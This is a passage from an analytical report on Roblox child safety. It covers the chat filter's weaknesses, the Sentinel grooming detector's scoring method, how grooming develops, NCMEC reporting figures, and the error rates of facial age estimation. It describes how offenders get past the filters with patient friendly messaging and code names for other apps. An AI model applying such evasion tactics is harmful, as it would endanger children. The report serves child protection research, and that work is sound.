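| Self-harm | 14 | 6 |

The 322 vary widely in seriousness. Some are children swearing at each other with odd spellings. Others involve requests for explicit pictures, or a player who panics because a stranger has found out where she lives.

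Kaushik and colleagues' figures don't really support their claim that grooming dominates the harmful behaviour they found. Grooming has the most confirmed cases partly because they read 80 possible cases of it, compared with 40 for profanity. Among all the conversations the model flagged, profanity and bullying were both more common than grooming. Their definition of grooming is also broad, and includes asking for someone's age or username, which children do with each other all the time.

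### Words and conversations

The main finding is that the filter was good at masking single offensive words but much worse when the harm lay in several messages taken together. It sometimes masked whole phrases, so it evidently does more than compare words with a list.

Suppose another player asks Nora how old she is, tells her she is funny, asks whether her parents are at home and then asks which other apps she has. A classmate might send any of these messages, but an adult who read all four in a row would be worried at once. A filter that checks each message separately would have to block an enormous amount of ordinary conversation to stop them.

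The large models that Roblox added in March may not solve this problem, because they only check messages that the small models can't classify confidently. A friendly question that a small model confidently misclassifies as harmless never reaches a large model that could detect the harm. The new version of the PII Classifier addresses the problem more directly. It analyzes a message together with the recent lines around it, including those of other players, and gives separate scores for asking for personal information, giving it, and trying to move someone to another platform.

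Kaushik and colleagues also followed 94 users whose messages the filter had already masked. Across 12,612 messages, they found that many of these users responded by changing the form of their messages while keeping the meaning. A small group of users wrote most of the masked messages. The researchers therefore suggest that Roblox use a slower, more capable model on the whole conversations of people whom the filter keeps catching, and carry that record from one game to the next. They admit that monitoring everyone this way would take too much computing power.

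This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, and it would probably reduce bullying and abuse. It would do less about a patient adult who is always polite and never triggers the filter, since that person looks less suspicious on this measure than a twelve-year-old who often swears.

### How far the study can be trusted

The 5,208 unsafe blocks are 13% of the study's total of 38,856, but that is not a reliable estimate of how many Roblox conversations are unsafe. When the researchers tested the screening model against their own labels, its precision was 31% and its recall 71%, so more than two-thirds of its flags were wrong and it missed more than a quarter of the unsafe blocks. Human reviewers confirmed a higher share, 73%, probably because the researchers only reviewed blocks about which the model was confident. They also chose the samples to find as many kinds of harm as possible, which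 is a poor way to measure how common harm is. They regard their results as a lower bound.

The study also doesn't give the recall of Roblox's filter. To calculate it, the researchers would need to know how many harmful messages the filter had stopped, but they saw those messages only as # signs. They couldn't see what happened to the senders later, either. Some senders whose messages got through may have lost their accounts the same day, after a report or an investigation.

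Several other limits affect how to read the results:

- The researchers didn't know the players' ages. Someone who claims in chat to be nine may be nine, or fifteen and joking.
- "RP" stands for role-play. Players in these games pretend to be parents, babies and criminals, and it can be hard to tell a threat from a scene. This may be why the researchers rejected more than half of the possible sexual content.
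- The recordings cover only public servers of four very social games. A game about racing cars may have far less chat of any kind, and private servers may be worse.
- Everything dates from before January 2026, when Roblox began to separate players in chat by estimated age, and from before it added the large models to its filter.

Some of the totals in the paper are also wrong. The masked lines for the four games add up to 88,723, so the printed total of 88,273 probably has two digits swapped. The messages per game add up to about 100,000 fewer than the stated total, a gap that matches the number of messages the researchers labelled by hand. The flagged conversations for each type of harm add up to 7,254 in the paper, but the correct sum is 6,780. The reviewed conversations add up to 537, but the paper gives 440, which is the sum of the 322 confirmed and 118 rejected cases. These errors suggest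 that the paper was hurried, but they barely change the share of masked lines and don't affect the central finding, which is based on conversations that people read.

Roblox does not appear to have replied publicly to the Arizona study. Help Net Security's news article about it, *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words*, contains no comment from the company. The closest Roblox has come to a response is changing its filter. It says the large models have cut the number of missed messages that share or request personal information to a twentieth of what it was. It hasn't said how many it was missing before, so the number still missed could be tiny or substantial. Repeating the study on chat from late 2026 would be a good way to test whether the changes worked.

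### Filters in other languages

The PII Classifier's 98% recall applies only to English. Al Shouk (2026) reported in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, published in the Emirati newspaper The National in November 2026, that the company had no comparable ability in Arabic. Roblox has switched off chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates. In June, some chat services were also off in most other Middle Eastern markets. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *New Accounts for Children Link Content and Communication to Real Age* that the company gave an Arabic-language newspaper seven reasons for this that month: four technical, two related to safety and one regulatory.

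Arabic is hard for chat filters. Its spoken dialects differ greatly, and young people often type them in Latin letters, with digits for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks. A filter trained mainly on English might treat a digit in the middle of a word as an attempt to disguise it, even though this is a normal spelling. Experts have also labelled fewer Arabic messages, and the company can't easily collect new ones from countries where chat is off.

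Roblox has tried to fill such gaps with AI-generated conversations, which it used to help expand the PII Classifier from 17 languages to 189. But Roblox gives only overall scores for the new version, and a high average could hide very poor performance in some languages. A ten-year-old in Dubai may also write quite differently from a language model imitating one in Arabic. The voice classifier has also expanded, from eight languages in July 2025 to 30 by August 2026, according to ROOST.

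The Arizona study provides little evidence about languages other than English, because its transcription software struggled with them. If the filter misses meaning spread over several messages in English, the language for which Roblox has the most data, it probably misses at least as much in Turkish or Thai.

Turning chat off protects children from everything a weak filter would miss, and it is more responsible than leaving chat on with that filter. It also prevents a child in Abu Dhabi from telling a friend where to meet in a game. A regulator's concerns were among the reasons for turning chat off, but a company would be unlikely to give up a popular feature across much of a region if it thought filter errors didn't matter.

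### The cost of blocking too much

Roblox says that it trains its systems to err on the side of removal. This seems right for a platform full of children, but removing harmless messages also causes problems. In one of Roblox's examples, a player tries to warn a friend about a monster and includes a swear word, and the friend sees only # signs. More seriously, a child who wants to tell someone that she is being hurt may need words that the filter is trained to block. Two friends who are tired of # signs may also move to an app with a weaker filter, even if no stranger has suggested it.

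Better models can reduce both false alarms and missed cases. In 2025, Roblox cut the false alarms of its personal information filter by 30%, which allowed it to catch 25% more of the real cases. A filter that wrongly blocks fewer messages can use a lower threshold, which catches more real cases.

Roblox's transparency figures are surprisingly little help in measuring over-blocking in chat. The company states that its systems detected rule violations in as little as 0.01% of the content uploaded between February and December 2024. Kaushik and colleagues found masks on 4.3% of chat lines, a rate more than 400 times as high. The gap is too large to be explained by the unusual amount of chat in the four games they studied. Roblox probably doesn't count most masked messages as violations, in which case the statistic leaves out the filter's most common action.

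The latest detailed figures are in Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers games, images and accounts as well as chat. In 2025, the company took 2.56 million measures against content or users in the EU on its own initiative, and 1.81 million (71%) involved no human decision. The largest named category was privacy violations, with about 659,000 measures. Only 3,417, or one in 750, were categorised as protection of minors, although an attempt to get a child's phone number might well count as a privacy violation.

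Users in the EU filed 3.13 million appeals that year, more than the number of measures, presumably because people can also appeal decisions that began with another player's report.

| Decision under appeal | Appeals | Reversed at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | 374,241 | 32% |
| Suspension or closure of an account | 2,755,763 | 11% |
| All appeals | 3,130,004 | 13% |

By Roblox's own judgement, a third of the removals that people challenged were therefore at least partly wrong. The share among all removals is probably much lower, because people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. But Roblox still reversed almost 296,000 suspensions and closures in one year in the EU alone, and some children who had done nothing wrong will not have appealed. Roblox decided most appeals within an hour.

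False alarms can also take up the time of people outside the company. American platforms send suspected cases of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to the police. In a letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley, Roblox wrote that it had changed its threshold for these reports to reduce the "noise" of cases nobody could act on. If it raised the threshold, investigators now have fewer useless reports to read, but they may never receive a few that would have led them to an exploited child.

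## Grooming: how it develops and how it is detected

An adult grooming a child may write for days without using a word that a chat filter would block. A detector therefore has to find a pattern across many friendly messages, preferably before the child is harmed.

### From first contact to exploitation

Researchers divide grooming into slightly different stages, but most describe roughly the same sequence. An adult contacts a child, and often many children, most of whom don't respond. The adult then gains the child's trust with attention, sympathy or presents. The child becomes isolated, keeping the friendship secret and relying on the adult more than on parents or friends. The adult then moves the conversation somewhere more private, usually another app. Finally, the adult exploits the child, which may involve sexual conversation, demands for pictures, blackmail or a meeting in person.

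Real cases are less orderly. In 2015, Pamela Black and colleagues analysed the chats of 44 convicted offenders and found the familiar elements, but not always in the expected order. Grooming can also be very quick. In 2023, the WeProtect Global Alliance, an international child protection body, reported that conversations on social gaming platforms took an average of 45 minutes to become high-risk.

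Online games suit the first two stages because strangers there have an ordinary reason to talk. Two players who have just played together don't need an introduction, and they can easily meet again the next day. Players can't tell someone's age from an avatar. Gifts are a normal part of play, and an item that costs an adult a few dollars in Robux may be something a ten-year-old has wanted for months. Children do all of this with each other every day, so an adult who does it attracts little attention.

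The last stage of grooming mostly happens on other platforms. Roblox doesn't let players send pictures in chat, so someone who wants pictures from a child needs another app. Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, says in S&P Global's *Roblox pushes lawmakers to coordinate child safety across platforms* (2026) that nearly every serious incident the company identifies involves a move to another platform. Police in Pennsylvania warn that offenders become harder to trace after such a move, according to WPXI's *How Pennsylvania troopers are working to educate parents on risks of popular* (2026).

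Police in Kelowna, British Columbia, charged a 19-year-old man with child luring and sexual exploitation, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. police charge Alberta man, 19, in alleged Roblox child-luring case* (2026). The investigation began when parents found sexualised messages on their child's Snap app. In a case like this, Roblox may have a record of the first friendly messages but not of what happened later.

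### How Sentinel scores a conversation

Roblox's main tool for detecting grooming is Sentinel, which has run on the platform since late 2024. Roblox released it as open-source software in August 2025, so other companies can use it and anyone can see how it works (Roblox, 2025).

An ordinary classifier needs many examples of what it is meant to detect, and confirmed grooming conversations are rare. Sentinel needs fewer because it measures how closely new messages resemble those in two collections, one harmful and one harmless, which Roblox calls indexes. At the time of the release, the harmful index contained 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators had found clear evidence of child endangerment. The harmless index comes from users with a long, clean record on Roblox, so it includes the platform's slang and the way children there write.

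Sentinel captures text chat in one-minute snapshots and converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each list defines an arrow, and messages with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions, even if they share no words. Sentinel compares the direction of each new message's arrow with those in each index using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

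Sentinel scores a message by dividing its similarity to the harmful examples by its similarity to the harmless ones (InfoQ, 2025). A plain ratio would exceed 1 when a message is closer to the harmful examples. The documentation released with the code, Roblox's *Sentinel* (2025), sets that threshold at 0.1, so the software presumably rescales the ratio. Sentinel ignores messages that don't clearly resemble either set of examples.

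Roblox gives "Where are you from?" as an example of a message that resembles the harmful index. Children ask each other this all the time, so one such message isn't enough to send anyone to a reviewer. Sentinel therefore collects the scores of a user's recent messages and looks at how they are distributed. An average would be a poor guide, since an offender's few revealing messages would disappear among the harmless ones. Sentinel uses skewness instead, which measures how lopsided a set of numbers is:

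skewness = average of (score − mean)³ ÷ (standard deviation)³

Cubing the differences gives a few unusually high scores a great deal of weight. These three invented players have the same average but very different patterns:

| Player | Message scores | Average | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 messages at 0, 10 at 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B | 18 messages at 0, 2 at 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.7 |
| C | 180 messages at 0, 20 at 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.7 |

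Player A writes nothing that stands out. Most of Player B's messages are harmless, but two closely resemble known grooming. Player C writes ten times as much as B in the same proportions and gets the same result, so writing more doesn't in itself count against a player.

Skewness is not enough on its own, though. If only one of B's 20 messages had been suspicious, B's skewness would rise to 4.1, although the evidence would be weaker. If half of B's messages had scored 0.5, it would fall to zero. The system therefore needs other conditions, and Roblox says it also flags users whose messages strongly resemble the harmful examples overall.

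### From a flag to a police report

According to its documentation, Sentinel prioritizes recall over precision, which is reasonable because a flag leads to an investigation and not directly to a punishment. Suppose a classmate who wants to come over and play asks Nora where she is, whether her parents are home and whether she can send a picture of her new hamster. Sentinel might well flag him, but a person who reads the conversation should see within a minute that nothing is wrong.

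Roblox says trained analysts, typically former FBI or CIA agents and other experts, read the flagged cases. Their decisions also supply new examples for the indexes, which helps Sentinel keep up with changes in how offenders write. But the harmful index contains only conversations that moderators recognised as harmful, so an offender whose approach resembles none of them may go unnoticed, and their conversations may never be added to the index.

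ROOST, which now distributes Sentinel, says that version 2.0 shows reviewers what caused a flag and lets other platforms test the system on their own labelled conversations. Open Source For You's *Roblox Open-Sources AI Safety Models* reports that this version achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.894 in tests with its default settings and 0.996 in the best configuration. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.996 is excellent, but rare cases are still hard to find. If the test reflected real use, the average offender would score lower than about 40,000 of every 10 million harmless users.

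When analysts find a suspected crime, Roblox reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). US law requires American companies to report suspected abuse images, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking once they know of them.

A report is useful only if an investigator can tell what happened and to whom. In March 2026, NCMEC criticised Roblox for failing to identify the victims in reports about chats, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Roblox later acknowledged that some people it had listed as victims might have been bystanders in the same chat. Between autumn 2025 and April 2026, the company began labelling its reports by type of offence and adding technical details that help police trace an internet connection. By August, NCMEC considered that reporting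 by Roblox and seven other companies had improved significantly, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

Sentinel may also not monitor all communication on Roblox. Hawley and Durbin have asked for documents about whether the company applies grooming detection to chat features that developers build into their own games, such as the noticeboard in Nora's forest.

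### What Sentinel has found

In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to NCMEC. Roblox attributed 35% of the cases it detected in that period to Sentinel's early detection. That share rose to nearly 70% in the 12 months to 7 August 2026, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*.

The increase is encouraging, but it could mean either that Sentinel is finding more cases or that other methods, such as players' reports, are finding fewer. Suppose Roblox used to find 1,000 cases, 350 of them through Sentinel. Sentinel's share would rise to 70% if it found 700 of the 1,000, but also if it still found 350 and other methods found only 150. Kaufman said in early 2026 that Roblox was getting fewer abuse reports about messaging since it began checking ages, so a drop in cases found by other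 methods may explain part of the increase.

The percentages also leave out every case that nobody detected. If Sentinel finds 70 of 100 known cases and another 900 go unnoticed, its recall is 7%.

The early figures are hard to reconcile with Roblox's total number of reports. If 1,200 reports were 35% of the total, Roblox would have made about 3,400 in the first half of 2025, yet it made 65,381 in the whole year. Either "cases" and "reports" are counted differently (one case may lead to several reports, for instance) or the number rose steeply in the second half. Kaufman's more recent figure, that algorithms flag, without a user's complaint, 75% of what Roblox reports to NCMEC, covers all the company's detectors, not just Sentinel.

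Despite these uncertainties, Sentinel is worth having. The Arizona study of Roblox chat found that a filter that checks messages one at a time misses a series of friendly messages, and some of Sentinel's 1,200 reports probably reached investigators earlier than they would have without it.

### How common is grooming?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many children are groomed by adults on Roblox or any other gaming platform. The largest counts come from reports to NCMEC. According to Hawley and Durbin, Roblox made 65,381 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025, more than double its 2024 total.

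Abuse may have increased, but Roblox also had more users, and 2025 was Sentinel's first full year. The REPORT Act, a US law passed in 2024, also began to require companies to report enticement and trafficking in the same way as abuse images. Across the industry, reports of child sex trafficking rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, which NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* attributes to the law.

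Meta, which makes more reports than any other company, argues that its high numbers reflect its investment in detection rather than a worse problem on its apps. The argument suits Meta, but it is basically sound, because a company that never looks for abuse could have none to report even if abuse were common on its platform.

Reports also miss much of what happens early in grooming. In its reply to Senator Chuck Grassley, Roblox (2026) wrote that merely suggesting a move to another platform would probably not be reportable, even though it breaks Roblox's rules. The company may therefore detect the most important warning sign and punish the sender without filing a report, which leaves the case out of the statistics.

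This may help explain a dispute between NCMEC and Roblox over sadistic online exploitation, in which groups or individuals pressure children into hurting themselves or others. NCMEC says that Roblox is a primary place where suspects meet and recruit children for abuse, but that the company reports extremely few such cases compared with the public. Roblox replied that NCMEC had given it only totals, without usernames it could investigate. Both could be right if recruitment starts on Roblox and the abuse happens elsewhere. NCMEC received more than 3,000 reports of sadistic online exploitation from all sources in 2025, which experts consider a small fraction of the true number, according to the Irish Examiner's *Cases of 'sadistic' online sexual exploitation of children surges globally, experts warn*.

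Comparisons over time will be difficult in 2026 too, because Roblox's new reporting threshold could lower its total without any change in abuse.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 1.4 million reports of online enticement across all platforms, 158% more than in 2024. More than 80,000 of them concerned sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), and in more than 800 an offender had travelled to meet a child. The 800 are probably the most informative about the worst outcomes, since travelling to meet a child is much less ambiguous than sending a message. However, NCMEC doesn't say how many involved games.

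An arrest is stronger evidence than a report that something serious happened, but arrests are a very incomplete count of cases. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2024 that US police had arrested at least 24 people since 2018 on charges of abducting or sexually abusing children they had groomed on Roblox. The news site Aftermath counted six more arrests linked to grooming on Roblox in the first half of 2025. Journalists can count only the cases that police or courts publicly connect to the platform. Many children never tell anyone, and police can't investigate every report they receive. The total of about 30 is therefore a minimum, and dividing it by Roblox's number of users would greatly understate the risk.

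Lawsuits contain more detail about individual cases. *Roblox fait l'objet de près de 200 poursuites liées à des accusations* (Loupia, 2026) reports that nearly 200 American families accuse Roblox of letting adults pose as children to approach their sons and daughters. The number of suits depends partly on how actively lawyers look for clients. Survivors have also described their experiences to a Senate subcommittee, as *Survivors of sexual abuse told lawmakers about their experiences on Roblox* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported in November. These accounts can describe a case from the first game to the abuse, including the parts that Roblox could not see, but they can't show how many other children had the same experience.

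Surveys can include people who never told the police or a platform. In a study published in 2022, David Finkelhor and colleagues asked 2,639 Americans aged 18 to 28 about their childhoods, and 5.4% described being groomed online by an adult before they turned 18. If that is even roughly right, grooming is far more common than the arrest figures suggest. But the study covered all online services and relied on memories of years when these platforms were quite different. It also found that people the victims already knew, such as partners, friends and acquaintances, committed most of the online sexual offences in the study, so a system that looks only for strangers would miss many offences.

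Test accounts, such as those in the Australian tests of adult contact, can show that an adult is able to reach a child on a given day, but not how often adults try.

The evidence shows that grooming on gaming platforms is not limited to a few isolated cases, but it can't be used to estimate a child's risk on Roblox or to determine whether that risk is rising. Surveying children every year with the same questions about the same named platforms would help more than another year of report totals.

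### Offenders and generative AI

Almost everything known about offenders' use of generative AI comes from outside games, and most of it concerns images. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports in 2025 that linked AI to child sexual exploitation. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April summary breaks them down as follows:

| What the report concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Submissions by Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
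| Using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how offenders used it | over 133,000 |
| Attempts to create abuse images from an uploaded file and a prompt | over 30,000 |
| Abuse images that companies identified in training data | over 12,000 |
| Creating or possessing AI-generated abuse images | over 7,000 |
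| Other uses, including exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

The total is badly misleading because Amazon later concluded that 99.6% of its reports, which concerned possible abuse images in AI training data, were false alarms. That leaves roughly 400,000 reports, of which about 182,000 clearly involved people who had AI-generated abuse images, or made or tried to make them. These reports show a serious problem, but they aren't evidence about grooming in games.

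Only the last row includes anything close to grooming, and it makes up less than 1% of the reports that didn't come from Amazon. The true share could be higher, because a company that receives a typed message usually can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote it, whereas an AI company can see a request to alter a picture.

Evidence from game platforms is very thin. *Sex offender busted on Roblox mid-call with child as Louisiana declares war* (Ruiz and Sabes, 2026) reports that in June 2026, deputies in Louisiana caught a registered sex offender talking to a child on Roblox while using voice-changing technology to pose as a teenage girl. The technology may have used generative AI, but voice changers existed long before generative AI. In GamesBeat's *How Roblox is walking the tightrope of growth vs child safety*, an interviewer suggested to Kaufman that people can also use AI to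 evade detection. Kaufman agreed that "it works both ways" but didn't describe a case.

Some offenders have probably tried using language models for grooming, since the models are cheap and good at imitating how people write. They could help one adult keep up more conversations, or write in a language the adult doesn't speak. Sentinel would have some chance of detecting this, because it compares the meaning of messages regardless of who or what wrote them. AI-altered pictures are more relevant to the last stage of grooming, when an offender may use them for blackmail. Roblox bans pictures in chat, which pushes that stage onto other apps.

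### Do strict limits push children elsewhere?

Roblox argues that strict rules on one platform drive children to others with less supervision. Nicky Jackson Colaco, its vice president of global public policy, told journalists in April 2026 that children "will find ways to platform-hop". The company wants lawmakers to consider all the apps children use together rather than separately.

Kaufman's statement about serious incidents, the warning from Pennsylvania and the Arizona study all support the well-established finding that offenders leave monitored platforms. Roblox can make these moves harder but probably can't stop them. Kaufman says that when the company blocks the names of other apps, players invent nicknames for them.

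There is much less evidence that strict limits make *children* leave. Communication on Roblox fell after the age checks began, but nobody has shown what children did instead. Some may have switched to Discord, talked in person, or played without chatting. Kaufman himself says moving between platforms is normal for children, including his own, so many would have used the other apps anyway.

Even if some children leave, the limits could protect more children than they endanger. Suppose that with open chat, 4 in every 100,000 children on a platform come to serious harm each year. Suppose also that strict limits cut this to 1 in 100,000, but some children move their chats to an app where the rate is 12 in 100,000. The limits would make children less safe overall only if more than about 27% of them moved. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

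A child who moves to another app to talk to classmates is also in less danger than one whom a stranger has persuaded to go there. The stranger has to meet the child first, and if limits on Roblox prevent that meeting, the stranger can't persuade the child to switch apps.

The argument is convenient for Roblox, which faces lawsuits, because it spreads responsibility across the industry. To its credit, Roblox has not used it to justify loosening its own rules, although an analyst quoted by S&P Global expects serious safety measures to hurt the company's growth in the short term. Roblox also helped found Lantern, a programme for technology companies to share warnings about accounts that may endanger children. Sharing warnings is a more useful response to off-platform moves than weakening limits, since a warning from Roblox could help another company recognise the same offender.

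Roblox switched off chat in the United Arab Emirates. Researchers could test the argument by checking whether children's use of other messaging apps then rose more there than in similar countries where chat stayed on.

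## Estimating players' ages and separating adults from children

A detector like Sentinel can find grooming only after an adult and a child have started talking. Roblox designed its age checks to keep most of those conversations from starting. Since January 2026, Roblox has required anyone who wants to chat to establish their age, usually by showing their face to a camera, and they can then chat only with people of a similar age.

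### From a face to an age band

When Nora asks to chat, the Roblox app has her take a short video of her face. Software from Persona, an identity-checking company hired by Roblox, first looks for signs that the camera is facing a live person rather than a photograph or a screen, a step S&P Global calls liveness detection. A model then estimates her age in years. Such models generally learn from a very large number of pictures of people whose ages are known. They use visible differences, such as the proportions of the face and the texture of the skin, and can estimate age without identifying the person.

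Roblox then tells Nora her age band, which is based on that number. Roblox (2025) set up six bands: under 9, 9–12, 13–15, 16–17, 18–20, and 21 or over. Players aged 13 or over can show an identity document instead of using the camera. Nora can't, so unless a parent steps in, her band depends entirely on the camera.

Roblox let players take the age check voluntarily from November 2025, required it in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands from December, and extended the requirement to the rest of the world in January 2026. By then, more than half of daily users in those three countries had completed the check, according to Roblox's *A New Era of Safety* (2026).

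### Who may talk to whom

In its reply to Ofcom, Roblox set out the limits as they stood in spring 2026:

| Player's age | Text chat in games | May chat with |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | Off unless a parent turns it on | Ages 5 to 12 |
| 9 to 12 | On | Ages 5 to 15 |
| 13 to 15 | On | Ages 9 to 17 |
| 16 to 17 | On | Ages 13 to 24 |
| 18 and over | On | Ages 16 and over |

Presumably both players' limits have to allow a conversation, so a 30-year-old can't chat with a 16-year-old even though the last row seems to permit it. The overlap between the rows lets two classmates keep talking when one of them turns 13, but it also lets a 15-year-old talk with a nine-year-old, and a 24-year-old with a 16-year-old. The system therefore separates adults from children under 16, while many parents would probably expect the cutoff to be 18.

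Players can get round the limits for people they know by making them "trusted friends". Roblox's *Friends are Back* (2026) explains that players aged 13 and over can add each other by scanning a code live or importing their phone contacts, which is supposed to show that they already know each other. A child under 13 needs a parent's approval, and if both children are under 13, both sets of parents must agree. A parent with a linked, age-checked account becomes a trusted friend automatically.

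Without an exception like this, Nora couldn't chat with her mother. But it also helps offenders who already know the child, and they committed most of the online sexual offences in Finkelhor's survey. A 13-year-old can add a coach or an uncle without asking a parent.

In June 2026, Roblox extended its age limits from chat to whole accounts, with two account types called Kids (ages 5 to 8) and Select (ages 9 to 15). Both types limit games by maturity label, and Dayanand reports in *Roblox rolls out new child accounts worldwide with tighter safety controls* that their catalogues also leave out social hangouts, free-form drawing and games about sensitive issues by default. A child moves automatically from Kids to Select at nine and to a standard account at 16. Until then, parents who link their accounts can block individual games and manage direct chat.

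Players who decline the age check can't communicate and can open only games in the Kids tier, according to S&P Global. This is a sensible default for a child of unknown age, but it also puts adults who refuse the check in the same games as five-year-olds, though without chat.

### What an average error of 1.4 years means

Roblox says the age models have a mean absolute error of 1.4 years for users under 18, based on tests by the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing body. This figure is the average gap between people's estimated and true ages, counting overestimates and underestimates alike.

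That is quite accurate for a picture of a face, but the bands have sharp edges, and a small error can put a child on the wrong side of one. How often this happens depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose they follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on the true age. The mean absolute error is then about 0.798 times the standard deviation:

standard deviation = 1.4 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 1.75 years

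The model reads a child who turns 12 today as 13 or over if its estimate is at least one year too high, which is 1 ÷ 1.75 = 0.57 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, about 28% of values are at least that far above the average. The same method gives the other shares in this table:

| True age | Estimated age | Share | What the error does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | Under 9 | 28% | Puts the child in a Kids account with chat off |
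| Exactly 12 | 13 or over | 28% | Lets the child chat with 16- and 17-year-olds, and add trusted friends without a parent |
| Exactly 15 | 16 or over | 28% | Lets adults chat with the child |
| Exactly 15 | 18 or over | 4% | Lets adults of any age chat with the child, who can also open games for adults |
| Exactly 20 | Under 16 | 1% | Lets the adult chat with children as young as nine |

The shares are higher for children closer to the next age band. Among all 12-year-olds, including those about to turn 13, about 39% would get an estimate of 13 or over. Many of these errors hardly matter, since getting a 13-year-old's permissions a month early does little harm to a child of 12 years and 11 months.

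The last row describes the most dangerous error and is also the least certain, because the 1.4 figure covers only under-18s. For a 25-year-old, the same calculation gives about a one in seven million chance of an estimate under 16, a number I would not trust or advise a parent to trust.

 A few adults look far younger than they are, and real errors usually include more extreme cases than a bell curve predicts.

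Even a low error rate would matter at this scale. If adults still made up 27% of checked users in September 2026, about 24 million adults played on an average day. If the check placed one in 1,000 of these adults in an age band below 16, about 24,000 could chat with nine-year-olds. Most would probably be 18 or 19 and mean no harm.

Roblox can make one kind of age error rarer only by making the opposite kind more common. When it introduced age estimation in 2025, Roblox told developers that it would "always consider the youngest estimated age". This is cautious when deciding what a child may see, but it is the wrong rule for deciding who may talk to children. If Roblox treated everyone as a year younger than estimated, the share of children aged exactly 12 who got a teenager's permissions would fall from 28% to 13%, but the share of 20-year-olds placed among under-16s would rise from 1% to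 4%. It would be safer to assume the youngest plausible age when deciding which games a player may play, and the oldest when deciding which children the player may contact.

Kaufman has said the system is accurate to within one or two years for ages of about 5 to 25, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). If the errors follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of estimates would be within two years of the true age.

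The check is still much better than asking players for their birth dates. The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026) reports that Fortnite and Minecraft rely on the age that users declare, so a child can pose as an adult, or an adult as a child, by typing a different birth year. Users who declare themselves adults can enter all-ages chat rooms and, in Minecraft, unmoderated servers that other people run.

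### Inferring age from behaviour

A face check can't show who uses the account a month later. Roblox therefore also compares each player's behaviour with their recorded age. When the two clearly don't match, it requires another age check, according to its *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026).

Roblox hasn't published a full list of the signals it uses to estimate players' ages. They probably include choice of games, hours of play and amount of spending, all of which can mislead. A father who plays pet games with his daughter may look like a child, and a ten-year-old who shares a tablet with her brother may look 16.

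The most worrying errors in age estimation are failures to identify adults who want to meet children. These adults have good reason to choose children's games, play after school and talk about what children talk about, so their behaviour may closely resemble a child's. A grooming detector is more likely to detect them because it analyses what they are trying to get from the child.

False alarms are likely to outnumber correct ones because few accounts classed as children's belong to adults. Suppose one in 1,000 does, and the system flags 80% of those but also 1% of the accounts that belong to children. For every million accounts, it would flag 800 adults and about 10,000 children. That is far too many false alarms to justify closing flagged accounts, but it is tolerable if the only consequence is another selfie. However, if the model estimated an adult's age as 14 from the first selfie, it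 may well do the same with the second.

### How the checks have worked

An age check can assign the wrong age even when the model estimates accurately. Roblox found that parents sometimes completed the check for their child using their own face, which gave the child an adult's age. Parents can now correct a child's age once, and users whom the system treats as adults can reset their check once. The reset helps children who were given an adult's age, but it also gives a 19-year-old a second chance to be estimated as younger than they are.

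Wired reported in January 2026 that players aged 18 and 23 had complained of being placed among minors, and that people were selling age-checked accounts on eBay for a few dollars. Sold accounts are a more serious problem than honest errors because the buyer can choose the age band. Roblox acknowledged to Ofcom that people can use someone else's account or share a device with a sibling or an adult, and pointed to its behavioural checks as the remedy. Other platforms have similar problems. In March, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2026), found that despite a national ban, a substantial proportion of the country's under-16s still had social media accounts, created new ones or passed age checks.

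Nobody outside Roblox knows how often its checks put real players in the wrong age band. The company told Ofcom in spring that it was still assessing the checks' overall impact. A useful first figure would be the share, broken down by age, of players whose band changed after they showed an identity document.

Chat went quiet immediately. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, played a clip in which the YouTuber Flamingo called this "the silent era of Roblox". Much of the silence arose because two players can chat only if both have taken the age check, and at the end of January only 45% of daily users had. If players joined servers at random, both people in a pair would have been checked about 20% of the time (0.45 × 0.45). With 64% checked by September, the figure rises to 41%, though the age limits rule out some of those pairs. Roblox has tried to improve the odds by matching players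 with others they can talk to.

The effect on the number of players is less clear. Daily users averaged 144 million in the last quarter of 2025 and had fallen 15% by the second quarter of 2026. Having less chat in games probably drove some people away, but several big hits of 2025 were also losing popularity. The number of users then partly recovered while the chat rule was still in force, which suggests that the rule was not the only cause of the fall.

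The rule also raises a privacy objection, because Roblox is asking tens of millions of children to show their faces to a company in order to talk to their friends. Roblox replies that the images are used only for the age check and that Persona deletes them immediately after processing. Roblox's *About Facial Age Estimation* also calls the check "entirely optional". Prompt deletion does protect children if Persona carries it out, but families can't verify that it does. "Optional" is harder to defend now that teenagers who haven't been checked lose access to most games as well as chat.

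Identity documents carry a greater risk than selfies that a company deletes at once. In October 2025, the chat app Discord disclosed that an attack on an outside contractor might have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users. Some of them had sent in the photos to appeal a decision about their age. Roblox keeps the result of each age check, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the verified data create new opportunities for advertisers.

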